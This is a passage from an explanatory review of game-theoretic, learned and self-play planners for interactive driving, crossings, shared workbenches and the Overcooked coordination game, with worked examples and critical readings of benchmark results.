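| Joint | One optimisation produces both | Expects others to carry out their part |
| Co-leader, or mutual | Forecast and plan adjust to each other | Needs more computation and a good model of reactions |

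### Bayesian Iterative Best Response

Distelzweig and colleagues' own planner, Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), is of the mutual type. It corrects black-box forecasts with a game, as the first section described, in these steps:

1. A neural network called LAformer gives each nearby car five possible trajectories for the next four seconds, with a probability for each. It forecasts every car separately.
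2. A rule-based planner called SPDM proposes 128 trajectories for the robot car, in its own lane and the neighbouring ones. All start with equal probability.
3. Each trajectory gets a reward R for progress, comfort and keeping clear of the other cars' trajectories. A conflict counts for more if the other trajectory currently has a high weight.
4. The planner multiplies the trajectory's weight w by exp(c × R), where c is its confidence in the game's account of that driver. A trajectory's new probability is its original probability times its weight, rescaled so that the total is one.
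5. The robot car updates first and the others follow in turn, each responding to the latest weights. After ten rounds, the robot takes its best trajectory.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how each round builds on the one before. The robot can merge or stay behind, and the forecast gives the driver in the next lane an 80% chance of holding speed and a 20% chance of slowing down. Merging is worth 3 to the robot, minus 4 times the probability that the driver holds speed. Holding speed is worth 1 to the driver, minus 4 times the probability that the robot merges. Staying behind and slowing down are each worth 0, and c is 1.

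| After round | Probability that the robot merges | Probability that the driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 2 | 56% | 34% |
| 3 | 86% | 4% |

In the first round, merging is worth 3 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the robot slightly favors staying behind. But the chance that it will merge is still high enough to make holding speed unattractive for the driver. The planner therefore predicts that she will slow down, which makes merging worth more in the second round, and it soon gives her yielding a probability close to 1. She hasn't done anything yet, so a planner like this needs to check whether she is behaving as the game predicts.

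BIBeR's check is the confidence c, which the planner updates with Bayes' theorem each time it observes the driver's position:

new c = c × L_game / (c × L_game + (1 − c) × L_forecast)

where L_game and L_forecast are the likelihoods of that position under the game's prediction and under the plain forecast. If c starts at 0.5 and the driver's position is three times as likely under the plain forecast, c falls to 0.25. A second observation like that brings it down to 0.1.

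With c at 0.1 for the driver, the probability that she holds speed falls only to 77% after three rounds, and the robot's probability of merging is 39%. After ten rounds, the probability of merging is 48%, so the robot stays behind, but an eleventh round would make it merge. Low confidence slows the game's influence but doesn't limit it, so the planner's caution depends partly on the fixed number of rounds.

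### Test traffic that reacts and test traffic that replays

The behaviour of the other cars in a simulator can decide which kind of planner looks best. In some tests, the other cars replay recordings. A replayed driver never brakes for the robot car, which makes the main assumption of a predict-then-plan system true and puts any manoeuvre that depends on someone yielding at a disadvantage. In other tests, the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance from the car in front. IDM cars respond to a robot once it is ahead of them, but much more uniformly than people do. In a third kind of test, a neural network trained on human driving controls the traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues use one called SMART.

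*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic in two other common simulators, CARLA and Waymax. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the NAVSIM benchmark doesn't react.

| Benchmark | Surrounding traffic |
|---|---|
| nuPlan, non-reactive mode | Replays recordings |
| nuPlan, reactive mode | IDM cars that follow the lane centre |
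| interPlan | IDM cars in the standard version |
| nuPlan and interPlan with SMART | A learned model that reacts |
| CARLA | Rule-based cars that react and change lanes, plus staged events |
| Waymax | IDM cars that follow the recorded paths of human drivers |
| NAVSIM | Does not react |

Routine tests also measure little of a planner's ability to interact with other road users. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that can't change lanes at all, scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. It scores 42 on interPlan, a set of 80 hand-made scenarios with parked vehicles, jaywalkers and dense traffic.

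### How much the game adds

BIBeR's closest competitor is SPDM, which generates the same proposals but chooses between them by assuming that every other car keeps its current velocity. Thirty of the interPlan scenarios are lane changes, ten each at low, medium and high traffic density.

| Test | Traffic | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| interPlan lane changes | SMART | 63.40 | 70.03 |
| Test14-hard (difficult nuPlan scenarios) | SMART | 75.01 | 75.72 |
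| Val14 | SMART | 88.53 | 87.36 |
| interPlan lane changes | IDM | 84.07 | 84.53 (filtered) |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 80.75 | 83.00 (filtered) |
| Val14 | IDM | 92.72 | 92.75 (filtered) |

The gain of 6.6 points in the first row is the 11% improvement that Distelzweig and colleagues report. It appears in dense traffic with the most human-like drivers available, where one would most expect a strategic model to help. But each of the 30 scenarios is worth up to 3.3 points, so two could account for the whole difference. BIBeR also differs from SPDM in having a learned forecast as well as a game, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

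The advantage almost disappears in IDM traffic. BIBeR's scores there come from a version that first filters out proposals that would hit a car moving at constant velocity. Without the filter, BIBeR scored 81.17 on the lane changes, which is below SPDM. LAformer learned from human drivers and forecasts IDM cars poorly, so the weak results may be due more to the simulator than to the game. SPDM's score drops by more than 20 points when SMART replaces IDM, which suggests that IDM traffic makes lane changes too easy.

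Distelzweig and colleagues also varied the number of rounds on a random selection of nuPlan scenarios. The score was 61.88 with no rounds, 89.89 with one and 90.92 with ten. The one-round result is essentially predict-then-plan, because the robot updates first and so responds to the uncorrected forecasts. The first jump is therefore not strong evidence for the game. The later rounds, in which the robot responds to the drivers' corrected behaviour, added about one point. A similar test on the lane changes would be more informative.

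Another ablation replaced LAformer with a predictor that forecasts all the cars together. This should capture interaction better, but the interPlan score fell from 55.59 to 49.37. The paper attributes the drop to the joint forecast already fixing one outcome for all the cars, such as the robot waiting, which leaves few alternatives in the game. Using the confidence estimate improved the time-to-collision score, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other parts of the score.

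### Falling back on the worst case

Tian and colleagues' 2021 method, which infers whether a driver is leading or following, uses confidence in a safety monitor rather than to adjust the plan, as BIBeR does. The monitor takes control from a separate planner when a collision might become unavoidable. To find that point, it calculates the set of situations from which the driver could force a crash whatever the robot did. A traditional monitor allows for every physically possible action by the driver, so the set is large and the monitor intervenes often. Tian's monitor shrinks the set by leaving out actions to which the game gives a very low probability. The set grows again when the driver's behaviour stops fitting the game.

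Tian and colleagues tested this on simulated drivers in a roundabout and on a highway, with 20 encounters in each condition. In the roundabout, a driver who followed the game triggered the traditional monitor at a rate of 23.3 and the new monitor at 4.7. When a distracted driver held the controls constant, the rates were nearly equal, at 42.1 and 41.7. There were no collisions with either monitor.

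They then removed each half of the method in turn:

- With the game but no confidence estimate, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters.
- With a confidence estimate but a model of drivers who ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the monitor intervened about as often as the traditional one, even with a cooperative driver.

The first result shows overconfidence and the second shows over-caution. The roundabout was the same in both, and only one part of the model changed. These results are better evidence for combining a game with a confidence estimate than BIBeR's overall scores are. However, the simulated drivers were simple, and the cooperative ones followed exactly the game that the monitor assumed. On recordings of 200 pairs of real cars, the method flagged fewer interactions as unsafe than the traditional monitor, but real drivers still broke its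 limits, so it was more cautious than they were.

When confidence falls, BIBeR returns to the plain forecast of what drivers will probably do, while Tian's monitor returns to guarding against everything they could do. The monitor therefore protects much better against a distracted driver, but the car may freeze again.

### Learning the driver's objective during the game

A planner can also try to correct its game when the game fits badly. Peters's planner treats the other driver's objective as unknown and estimates it while driving. It solves the game for its current estimate, compares the equilibrium with the driver's observed motion, and changes the estimate in the direction that would improve the match. It then plans the robot's motion with the new estimate. This process solves an inverse game continuously. It requires the rate at which the equilibrium shifts when the objective changes,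 much as Sadigh's planner needed the rate at which a driver's response shifts with the car's plan. Peters's planner also handles hard constraints such as collision avoidance, and he demonstrated some of the methods in his thesis on a mobile ground robot.

A single estimate can be wrong, so Peters also developed contingency games, in which the robot plans for several possible human objectives at once. The plan begins the same way for all of them, then branches when the robot expects to know which one the human has. Suppose 75% of drivers would yield to a merge and the rest never would. With the merging payoffs, merging straight away is worth 4 × 0.75 − 20 × 0.25 = −2, and waiting is worth 1. If the robot can move into position and find out which kind of driver it faces before it commits, it can merge in front of those who yield and wait for the others, which is worth 4 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 =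 3.25. A planner that expects never to find out would wait, while one that assumes the driver will yield because most do would merge at once.

Lidard and colleagues (2024) took yet another approach and blended a learned policy with the game's solution. In their game, each driver loses reward for departing from a policy learned from data, and a parameter λ sets how heavily the departure counts. For a one-off choice, the best policy under such a penalty is

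P(action) ∝ P_learned(action) × exp(reward / λ)

One round of BIBeR's reweighting has exactly this form, with c in place of 1/λ. A high λ, or a low c, keeps the prediction close to the data. Both methods combine learned forecasts and strategic reasoning in adjustable proportions. The main practical difference is that BIBeR sets the balance from what each driver has just done.

### Forecasts that depend on the car's own plan

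Several planners from 2026 use a predictor instead of an explicit game to forecast what would happen under each plan. SMART makes this fairly easy because it generates traffic half a second at a time, with each car's next movement depending on what all the cars have done so far. To forecast the reaction to a lane change, the planner replaces the robot car's movements with those of the lane change and uses SMART to generate the rest.

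*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) assumes that drivers respond more to the general intent of a manoeuvre than to its exact shape. Its planner therefore uses SMART to forecast reactions to only five varied plans, such as an early or a late lane change. It then improves each plan by testing small variations against the same forecast, with a penalty for straying too far from the original plan. Without this penalty, the car made more progress, but its time-to-collision score fell by more than 6 points because it was relying on reactions to a plan it was no longer following.

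INTERACT scored 89.07 on the interPlan lane changes in IDM traffic, compared with 84.53 for the filtered version of BIBeR. More usefully, Distelzweig and colleagues changed only the forecast and left the rest of the planner alone. These are the changes in score relative to forecasts that depend on the plan:

| Forecast | interPlan lane changes | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, ignoring the car's plan | −4.36 | +0.14 |
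| Constant velocity | −3.79 | −1.24 |

In lane changes, the sophisticated forecast that ignored the car's plan did no better than assuming everyone keeps their velocity. This supports the argument that better forecasts alone won't free a stuck car. The loss came from reduced progress, and none of the three versions had any collisions. On the other set, where drivers' reactions matter less, linking the forecast to the plan made no real difference.

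Mustafa and colleagues warn that plan-conditioned forecasts can make a car too assertive, because they treat it as a leader to whom others adapt. The training data could add to this, because people tend to change lanes when they can see that someone is letting them in. A predictor may learn that lane changes and yielding go together, and then predict yielding when nobody is letting the robot in. Mustafa and colleagues' planner samples several possible reactions to each candidate plan and averages the cost and collision risk over them, so a single cooperative forecast can't justify a merge. Plans that make the other driver's intention clearer also tend to have a lower expected cost, so the car can edge forward to see how the driver reacts, even without the separate reward for information that Sadigh used. In simulation, they found the planner safer and more efficient than both predict-then-plan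 and a plan-conditioned method that did not probe.

### Driving policies from self-play

Self-play removes the separate driver model. In Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulator, Gigaflow, one neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and learns by trial and error from all of them. Each agent has random reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. Agents can't see each other's weights, so they have to respond to different behaviours without knowing them in advance. After 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human data, the network could merge in turn with other cars and resolve gridlock. It scored 93.8 on the nuPlan driving benchmark, against about 92 for the best earlier specialist systems.

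Wu and colleagues' TerraZero, from the company Applied Intuition, raised this to 94.19. It also scored 70.87 on the 80 interPlan scenarios, where the filtered BIBeR scored 60.05 and INTERACT 58.29. SPDM, which assumes constant velocity, also beat both of these interactive planners, scoring 63.66 when it considered 60 proposals at a time. Wu and colleagues attribute TerraZero's gain to practice with construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, so the result isn't mainly about negotiation between drivers. On the full set of 335 interPlan scenarios, INTERACT scored higher than TerraZero, 79.11 to 71.31. Wu and colleagues give no separate score for lane changes.

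These scores show that a car can handle simulated traffic very well without a hand-built model of other drivers, but they are weaker evidence that it has learned human conventions. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) examines this directly, using a smaller Gigaflow-style policy trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia. In 63 scenarios, one car on a main road and another on a side road approached the same junction or roundabout. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have yielded. Hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the outcome in only one scenario.

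The cars solved the problem of equilibrium selection among themselves by settling on a convention that would confuse people in Tartu. This is unsurprising, since Sisask and colleagues gave them no reward for respecting the line and they could avoid crashing into copies of themselves without the human rule. In CARLA, where other software controlled the traffic, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, and neither car did anything to end the standoff. Sisask and colleagues list too much reliance on other cars' cooperation among the policy's faults. Self-play has produced similar mismatches in cooperative games.

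A small amount of human data seems to help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then ran self-play with a simple reward for reaching a destination safely and a penalty for straying from the imitator's choices. In replayed human traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% of scenarios to 0.7%, and the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had at-fault collisions in 1.6% of scenarios.

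The cars in that test couldn't respond, however, so a policy that keeps its distance and never counts on anyone yielding does well whether or not it could negotiate a gap with a person. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested with IDM cars, and they note that it is unclear how far any of these results carry over to real roads. Self-play can also be made to look more human without human data. Wu and colleagues report a realism score of 0.741 for the simulated cars of *SPACeR* (2025), which uses a large model of human driving as the anchor, and 0.740 for those of TerraZero, which learned without human trajectories.

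The self-play results weaken the claim that a car needs a hand-built strategic model to drive competently in interactive traffic. Much of the hand work has moved into reward terms and randomised driving styles. But a self-play policy follows whatever conventions emerged in training, and the policies described here don't explicitly estimate whether the driver in the next lane shares them. BIBeR and Tian's monitor both estimate how well their models fit each driver. Tian's monitor also works with any planner, so engineers could add it to a self-play policy and use a game model only to decide when to stop trusting the policy.

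## Deciding who goes first at a crossing or a shared workbench

A pedestrian and a car are about to reach the same point at the same time. Each has the objective of crossing quickly without a collision, and each knows the other's objective. They can still collide, or both stop, because "the car goes first" and "the pedestrian goes first" are both equilibria, like the two in the merging game. They need a way to settle on the same equilibrium, and knowing more about each other's objectives wouldn't give them one.

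Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, isolated this problem in simulation by giving the robot everyone's objectives. When two agents' paths crossed, there were two equilibria, and whoever went first did slightly better on their own objective. With three agents, there were eight equilibria. The robot solved the game from 50 random starting points, compared the resulting equilibria with how the simulated people were moving, and played its part in the closest match. Over 100 runs, everyone did better on their own objectives than when the robot picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. However, the simulated people were already playing one equilibrium together, so the robot only had to identify it.

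### Caring about the other side's payoff

Considerate drivers might seem less likely to get into this kind of conflict. Psychologists describe how much a person values someone else's outcome with an angle φ, called their social value orientation:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

At 0° the person cares only about themselves, at 45° they weight both rewards equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person. At −45° they are competitive and gain from the other's loss.

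Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, built this angle into a driving game. They learned the reward functions from recorded driving with inverse reinforcement learning. Their car calculates how a nearby driver would move at each of several angles, checks which prediction best matches the driver's actual movement, and solves for a Nash equilibrium with the estimated angle. They tested the predictions on 92 recorded motorway merges, against a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between purely selfish drivers reduced the prediction error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each merge reduced it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%.

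These angles may not measure how much drivers care about each other. In one merge, the driver in the target lane looked selfish at two seconds, more considerate at five seconds as they dropped back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. People's concern for strangers probably doesn't change that fast, so the angle may partly reflect whose turn it was. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) also argues that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about themselves or others.

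Caring about the other side doesn't settle who goes first either. The merging game has the same two equilibria at every angle from 0° to 90°. If the person yields, for example, merging gives the robot 4 and the person 2, while waiting gives them 0 and 1, so merging is better at any of these angles. At 45° both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the robot merges, because their payoffs add up to 6 there and to 5 in the one where it waits. At 90° each prefers the equilibrium in which the other goes first, and if both act on that preference, neither goes.

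*Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020) describes the same problem between two fully altruistic players. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, found that leader-follower planners are prone to such conflicts too. They proposed a reward that accounts for both sides' altruism, which made conflicts less common and explained human participants' choices better than earlier game-theoretic driving models. More consideration can also affect the equilibrium in odd ways. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, show that in some simple games with quadratic costs, the equilibrium actions grow without limit as the two sides' angles change.

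### How people settle the order

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, looked for the norms that people use. Their 96 participants played 3,456 games against each other. In each game, one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, both heading for the same crossing. The players could change their speed but not direction. Each started with 50 points and lost about 17 for each second of speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 were gone. The first player across gained 50. In a collision, the vehicle's score became −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

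Some starting positions and speeds favoured one side. From a balanced start, the two would reach the crossing at the same moment if neither changed speed. One second of acceleration takes either player to top speed. If each player had to choose once, at the start, and stick to it, a balanced game would look like this, with the vehicle's score first:

| | Pedestrian accelerates | Pedestrian keeps speed |
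|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle accelerates** | −100, −150 | 83, 50 |
| **Vehicle keeps speed** | 50, 83 | −100, −150 |

The two equilibria are the cells in which one side accelerates and the other keeps its speed. Players who randomised at the equilibrium rates would collide about half the time. Randomising works better when there are many chances to yield. In Soni and Fox's experiment, a vehicle played chicken with pedestrians and made a new random choice every half second. In their model, once one side slows down and the other doesn't, the order is settled and both move at full speed. Pedestrians went first from 57% of the contested positions.

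Players in Yang and colleagues' game could also correct their choices during play. In the games with the highest combined scores, one player accelerated early while the other kept a constant speed. In games with middling scores, both accelerated before one of them braked. In the lowest-scoring games without a collision, both accelerated and then both braked. Yang and colleagues compared these groups and identified three principles behind good coordination.

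One is outcome predictability, meaning that both players can tell early on who will go first. To measure it, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to look at the last second of movement and give probabilities for three outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide. The uncertainty at any moment is the entropy of these probabilities,

−Σ p log₂ p

which is 1.58 bits when the three are equally likely and 0.57 bits when they are 90%, 5% and 5%. They add this up over the whole game. Good games typically stay below 5.27, which is equivalent to about 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty.

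Another principle is value alignment, in which one side claims priority and the other gives way. Yang and colleagues measure this with a social value orientation angle, but they calculate it from the players' speeds:

tan(angle) = exp(other's average speed) / [exp(own average speed) × exp(own current speed − typical speed)]

The speeds are scaled to make the pedestrian and the vehicle comparable. Suppose both players have had the same average speed so far. A player now moving one unit faster than typical has an angle of about 20°, and one moving one unit slower has an angle of about 70°. The angles of a fast player and a slow one therefore add up to 90°, those of two fast players to about 40°, and those of two slow players to about 140°. In the best games the sum quickly settled near 90°, and in collisions it stayed below 90°.

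One limitation of this measure is that the average speeds cancel out when the two tangents are multiplied, so the angles sum to 90° whenever the two current speeds average out to the typical speed. If two players have the same average speed and are both moving at the typical speed, each has an angle of 45°, and from a balanced start they are on course to collide.

The remaining principle, advantage awareness, can break such a tie. Players who started closer or faster usually went first. When the start was even, the vehicle went first more often, presumably because the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision. Identical agents can take different roles only if their situations differ, and when Yang and colleagues had copies of an artificial agent play each other, the versions without this principle scored lower.

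### Language models at the crossing

Yang and colleagues then gave the game to five large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. They chose small, fast models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. Even these were too slow to play live. Instead, each model took over one player at 6,924 points in the recorded games and controlled it for two seconds while the other player's recording continued. The prompt explained the rules and told the model to maximise its own score. The neural network that predicts outcomes then estimated how the model had changed the odds:

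| Model | Collision risk compared with people | Chance of going first compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Llama-4-Maverick | Higher | No higher |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower | Lower |

Asking the models to predict the other player's movement before choosing a speed made no significant difference. Telling them to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing made them safer, but they gave way too much. With a prompt that included the three principles, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often. GPT-5.4-Mini was still more cautious than people, though less so than with the other prompts. As with replayed traffic, this test may have penalised models for claiming priority.

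For the live test, Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each of the four prompts. Twenty-four new participants played 18 games against each network, without knowing that their opponents were artificial. The approximate scores below are calculated from the percentage differences and average participant scores in the paper.

| Agent's instructions | Agent's score | Person's score | Total |
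|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own score | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Predict the opponent first | 47 | 31 | 79 |
| Fear collisions | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Follow the three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| *Two people playing each other* | 41 | 41 | 83 |

The agent that followed the principles achieved nearly four times the baseline's total and 43% more than pairs of people did. Most of the gain over human pairs went to the agent's human partner, who earned 68 points instead of 41.

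The fourfold improvement reflects the weakness of the baseline more than the effect of the norms. The baseline was a small copy of a fast language model, with no advice on how to coordinate. At the points where the models took over, people had kept their speed a third of the time, while DeepSeek with the baseline prompt did so two-thirds of the time. From a balanced start, keeping speed leads to a collision if the person does the same. The instruction to fear collisions raised the total to 106, and adding the principles raised it only another 12%.

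The scoring rule also turns small differences in safety into large differences in score. A pair loses 250 points for a collision and earns perhaps 130 for a good crossing, so about ten fewer collisions per 100 games would account for the whole lead over human pairs.

The prompt with the principles also included the running uncertainty and both players' angles, which the other prompts left out. It stated whether the model had an advantage at the start and, if so, advised it to accelerate. In the middle and later stages, it instructed a vehicle to be more assertive and a pedestrian to be more willing to yield. The model therefore had a rule for choosing an equilibrium and didn't have to work one out. The result is good evidence that such a rule helps, but weaker evidence that a language model can coordinate by reasoning about norms in general.

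### A robot arm that infers the order

A robot can also try to find out which equilibrium the person is playing. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, using two simulated arms at a shared workbench. Each arm had to move its own block to another spot, and the arms could get in each other's way. The robot considered eight plans for each arm, including staying still, and simulated all 64 combinations. It compared plans by the time they took, treating a collision as taking infinite time. It then found the equilibria and discarded any that were worse for both arms than another equilibrium.

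Bansal and colleagues compared four robots:

- The defensive robot assumed that the person would do whatever was worst for it, so it often waited.
- The selfish robot insisted on the equilibrium in which it finished soonest.
- The norm-following robot favoured the equilibrium with the shortest finishing time for either arm, so the arm with the shortest clear path usually went first.
- The inferring robot started from the same norm and combined it with an estimate of whether this person tended to go first or give way, which it updated as they moved.

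The norm is a probability distribution over equilibria:

P(equilibrium) ∝ exp(−λ × the shorter of the two finishing times)

This rule works only when the situation is uneven. A similar rule would not help in the merging game, because whoever goes first gets 4.

Bansal and colleagues tested the inferring robot in 30 trials with simulated people who were randomly defensive, selfish or norm-following. They report that it had less than half as many collisions as the best baseline and finished sooner, though the defensive robot was even safer. The simulation stopped the arms just before they touched, so the collision counts are counts of safety stops.

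Six people then controlled the other arm with a gamepad, for six trials each with the defensive, selfish and inferring robots. The whole task took 36.2% longer with the defensive robot than with the selfish one, although people finished their own part soonest with the defensive robot. With the inferring robot, the task took about as long as it did with the selfish one or with pairs of people acting naturally. But the inferring robot also had the most safety stops, although Bansal and colleagues had predicted it would have significantly fewer than the selfish robot. They didn't run significance tests with so few people, so the ranking may not hold up in a larger study.

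The extra stops may have happened because a person who is adapting to a robot finds it hard to predict one that is adapting to them. With the defensive and selfish robots, stops became less frequent over the six trials as people learned what to expect. With the inferring robot, they increased at first and then levelled off. Bansal and colleagues point out that the robot could act faster than the participants, which made it easy to let the selfish robot go first. The stops carried no time penalty, so the completion times don't reflect the disruption that stops would cause on a real workbench.

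Unfortunately, Bansal and colleagues didn't test the norm-following robot with people. Such a test would have shown whether a fixed rule that depends on the situation is easier for people to learn than the behavior of a robot that keeps revising its model of them. The norm-following robot would be nearly as predictable as the selfish one, but it wouldn't always go first.

### A norm as an objective or as a rule for choosing

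Yang and colleagues argue that neither imitating people nor optimising a reward is enough to recover the norms of coordination. To test imitation, they trained four small networks on people's decisions. One network was trained on only the best games, and the others on progressively wider selections. In games between artificial agents, none of the four matched the agent that followed the principles. The network trained on only the best games did worst, probably because those games included no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

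This shows a limit of copying, but it doesn't show that the norms are missing from the data, since Yang and colleagues found the principles by analysing the same games. A good copy of average players should score about as well as they do, and the agent with the principles had already beaten average players.

Their claim about rewards is harder to reconcile with their own supplementary experiment, in which they trained two more agents by trial and error. The first agent's reward was based on its own score, with some terms to guide learning. The second agent's reward added penalties for high uncertainty and for angles that didn't sum to 90°. In a tournament of ten agents, the second agent had the highest individual and total scores, and the language-model agent that followed the principles came close behind. The second agent's estimated collision probability settled at about 0.05 in training,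 compared with 0.15 for the first. Norms written into an objective therefore worked at least as well as norms written in a prompt.

The narrower claim, that optimising the task score alone doesn't produce the norms, is more plausible but still uncertain. The second agent's reward also included the two players' combined welfare and gave twice as much weight to the risk of collision, so the experiment can't show how much the norms contributed. The second agent also earned more for itself than the first, which was trained on its own score. The first agent could have earned as much by behaving the same way, so its training had probably stopped at a poor solution.

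Engineers can therefore write a norm into the objective, as in this experiment, or use it to choose between equilibria, as Bansal and colleagues did. In the merging game, suppose local custom is that cars already in the lane go first. An engineer could subtract 5 points whenever the robot merges out of turn. Merging in front of a driver who yields would then be worth −1 to the robot instead of 4, while waiting would still be worth 0, so the only remaining equilibrium would be the one in which the robot waits. Alternatively, the engineer could leave the payoffs unchanged and have the robot expect that equilibrium.

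Both robots wait for a driver who keeps a steady speed. If the driver slows down to let the robot in, the robot with the original payoffs can take the gap, because merging is now worth 4 and waiting is worth 0. The robot with the penalty keeps waiting, and so does the driver. A rule for choosing equilibria is more flexible, but it helps only if the person follows the same rule. The private conventions that agents form in self-play have the same weakness.

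The difference also matters for a robot that learns objectives by watching people, because it could mistake a norm for a preference. Where traffic on a roundabout has priority, a driver gives way on entering and then expects entering drivers to do the same. A robot that inferred the driver's values from each moment separately would conclude that the driver had turned from considerate to selfish within a few seconds. The shifting angles that Schwarting and colleagues estimated during a merge may have a similar explanation.

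## Cooking with a partner in a shared kitchen

Two cooks who share a kitchen and are scored together both want to serve as many soups as possible. Each already knows the other's objective and, unlike in the merging game, their interests don't conflict. As at the crossing, though, they still have to settle on one of several good ways of working together. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study how to train a computer-controlled cook to coordinate with a human partner.

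By 2019, self-play and similar methods had produced programs that did very well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argued that training without people works in these games because the games are competitive.

### Mistakes by an opponent and mistakes by a partner

Two small games illustrate the argument. In each, the program goes left or right, and then the person does. In the competitive game, the person tries to keep the program's score low. The program goes right, where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3. When the person makes a mistake, the program gets 7.

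In the other game, both players get the same payoff. The program goes left because a perfect partner would then choose the branch worth 8. The person chooses the other branch by mistake, and both get 1, the worst score in the game.

Write R(a, h) for the program's payoff when it chooses a and the person chooses h. Against a perfect opponent, the program can secure

max over a of [min over h of R(a, h)]

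and any mistake by the opponent leaves it with at least that much. With a perfect partner, it expects

max over a of [max over h of R(a, h)]

and any mistake by the partner leaves it with at most that much. Assuming perfect play therefore gives a guarantee in the competitive game and a best case in the shared one. The competitive program may still miss a chance to exploit a weak opponent, but it never gets less than it planned for.

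In a common-payoff game, how much a program loses by assuming a perfect partner depends on its other options. Suppose going right gives a payoff of 6 whatever the person does. If the person makes a mistake with probability p, going left has an expected payoff of 8(1 − p) + p, or 8 − 7p. Going right is therefore better once p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A program that assumes a perfect partner still goes left, however often the person makes mistakes.

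### The kitchens and the agents

In Carroll and colleagues' game, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move one square, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens pose different problems:

| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily get in each other's way |
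| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks collide unless they go round in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round |

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and kept about 16 recordings per kitchen after removing very poor ones. They split the recordings in half and trained an imitation model on each half. One model was available for training the agents, and the other served as a simulated human partner in the tests.

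They compared six agents:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Learns by trial and error with copies of itself |
| Population training | Learns with a population of three agents, in which copies of the best replace the worst |
| Joint planner | Computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks, takes one step, then plans again |
| Imitation | Copies what people did in the recordings |
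| Learner with a human model | Learns by trial and error with the imitation as its partner |
| Planner with a human model | Plans around the imitation's predicted actions |

The human model was a black-box imitation, much like the predictors in the merging experiments. A small neural network took 64 hand-chosen features, such as the positions of the other cook and the nearest onion, and gave a probability for each action. It had no learned objective, because the game already defined the score. It wasn't game-theoretic either, because it didn't predict what the other cook would do next, although it could react to where that cook was standing, as people had in the recordings.

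### Results with simulated and real partners

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the simulated human, they did much worse and struggled to match the imitation agent. The learner with a human model did better than both. It came closer to the score of a reference agent that had trained with the same model used in the test, a score that shows roughly what was achievable with that partner.

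In the study with real people, each of 60 participants played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The learner with a human model outscored the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its lead across all five kitchens was significant against both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some cases, it and a person also did significantly better than two people playing together.

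This result is weaker than the one in simulation. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games that were broken or in which participants were mostly testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). They suggest that the gap was smaller than in simulation because real people learned to work around the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving hatch even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move, which the simulated human couldn't learn to do.

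The trained cook was also more flexible. In Coordination Ring, it took the shortest path when fetching a soup, even if a person was in the way, but it tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

### The planner that got stuck

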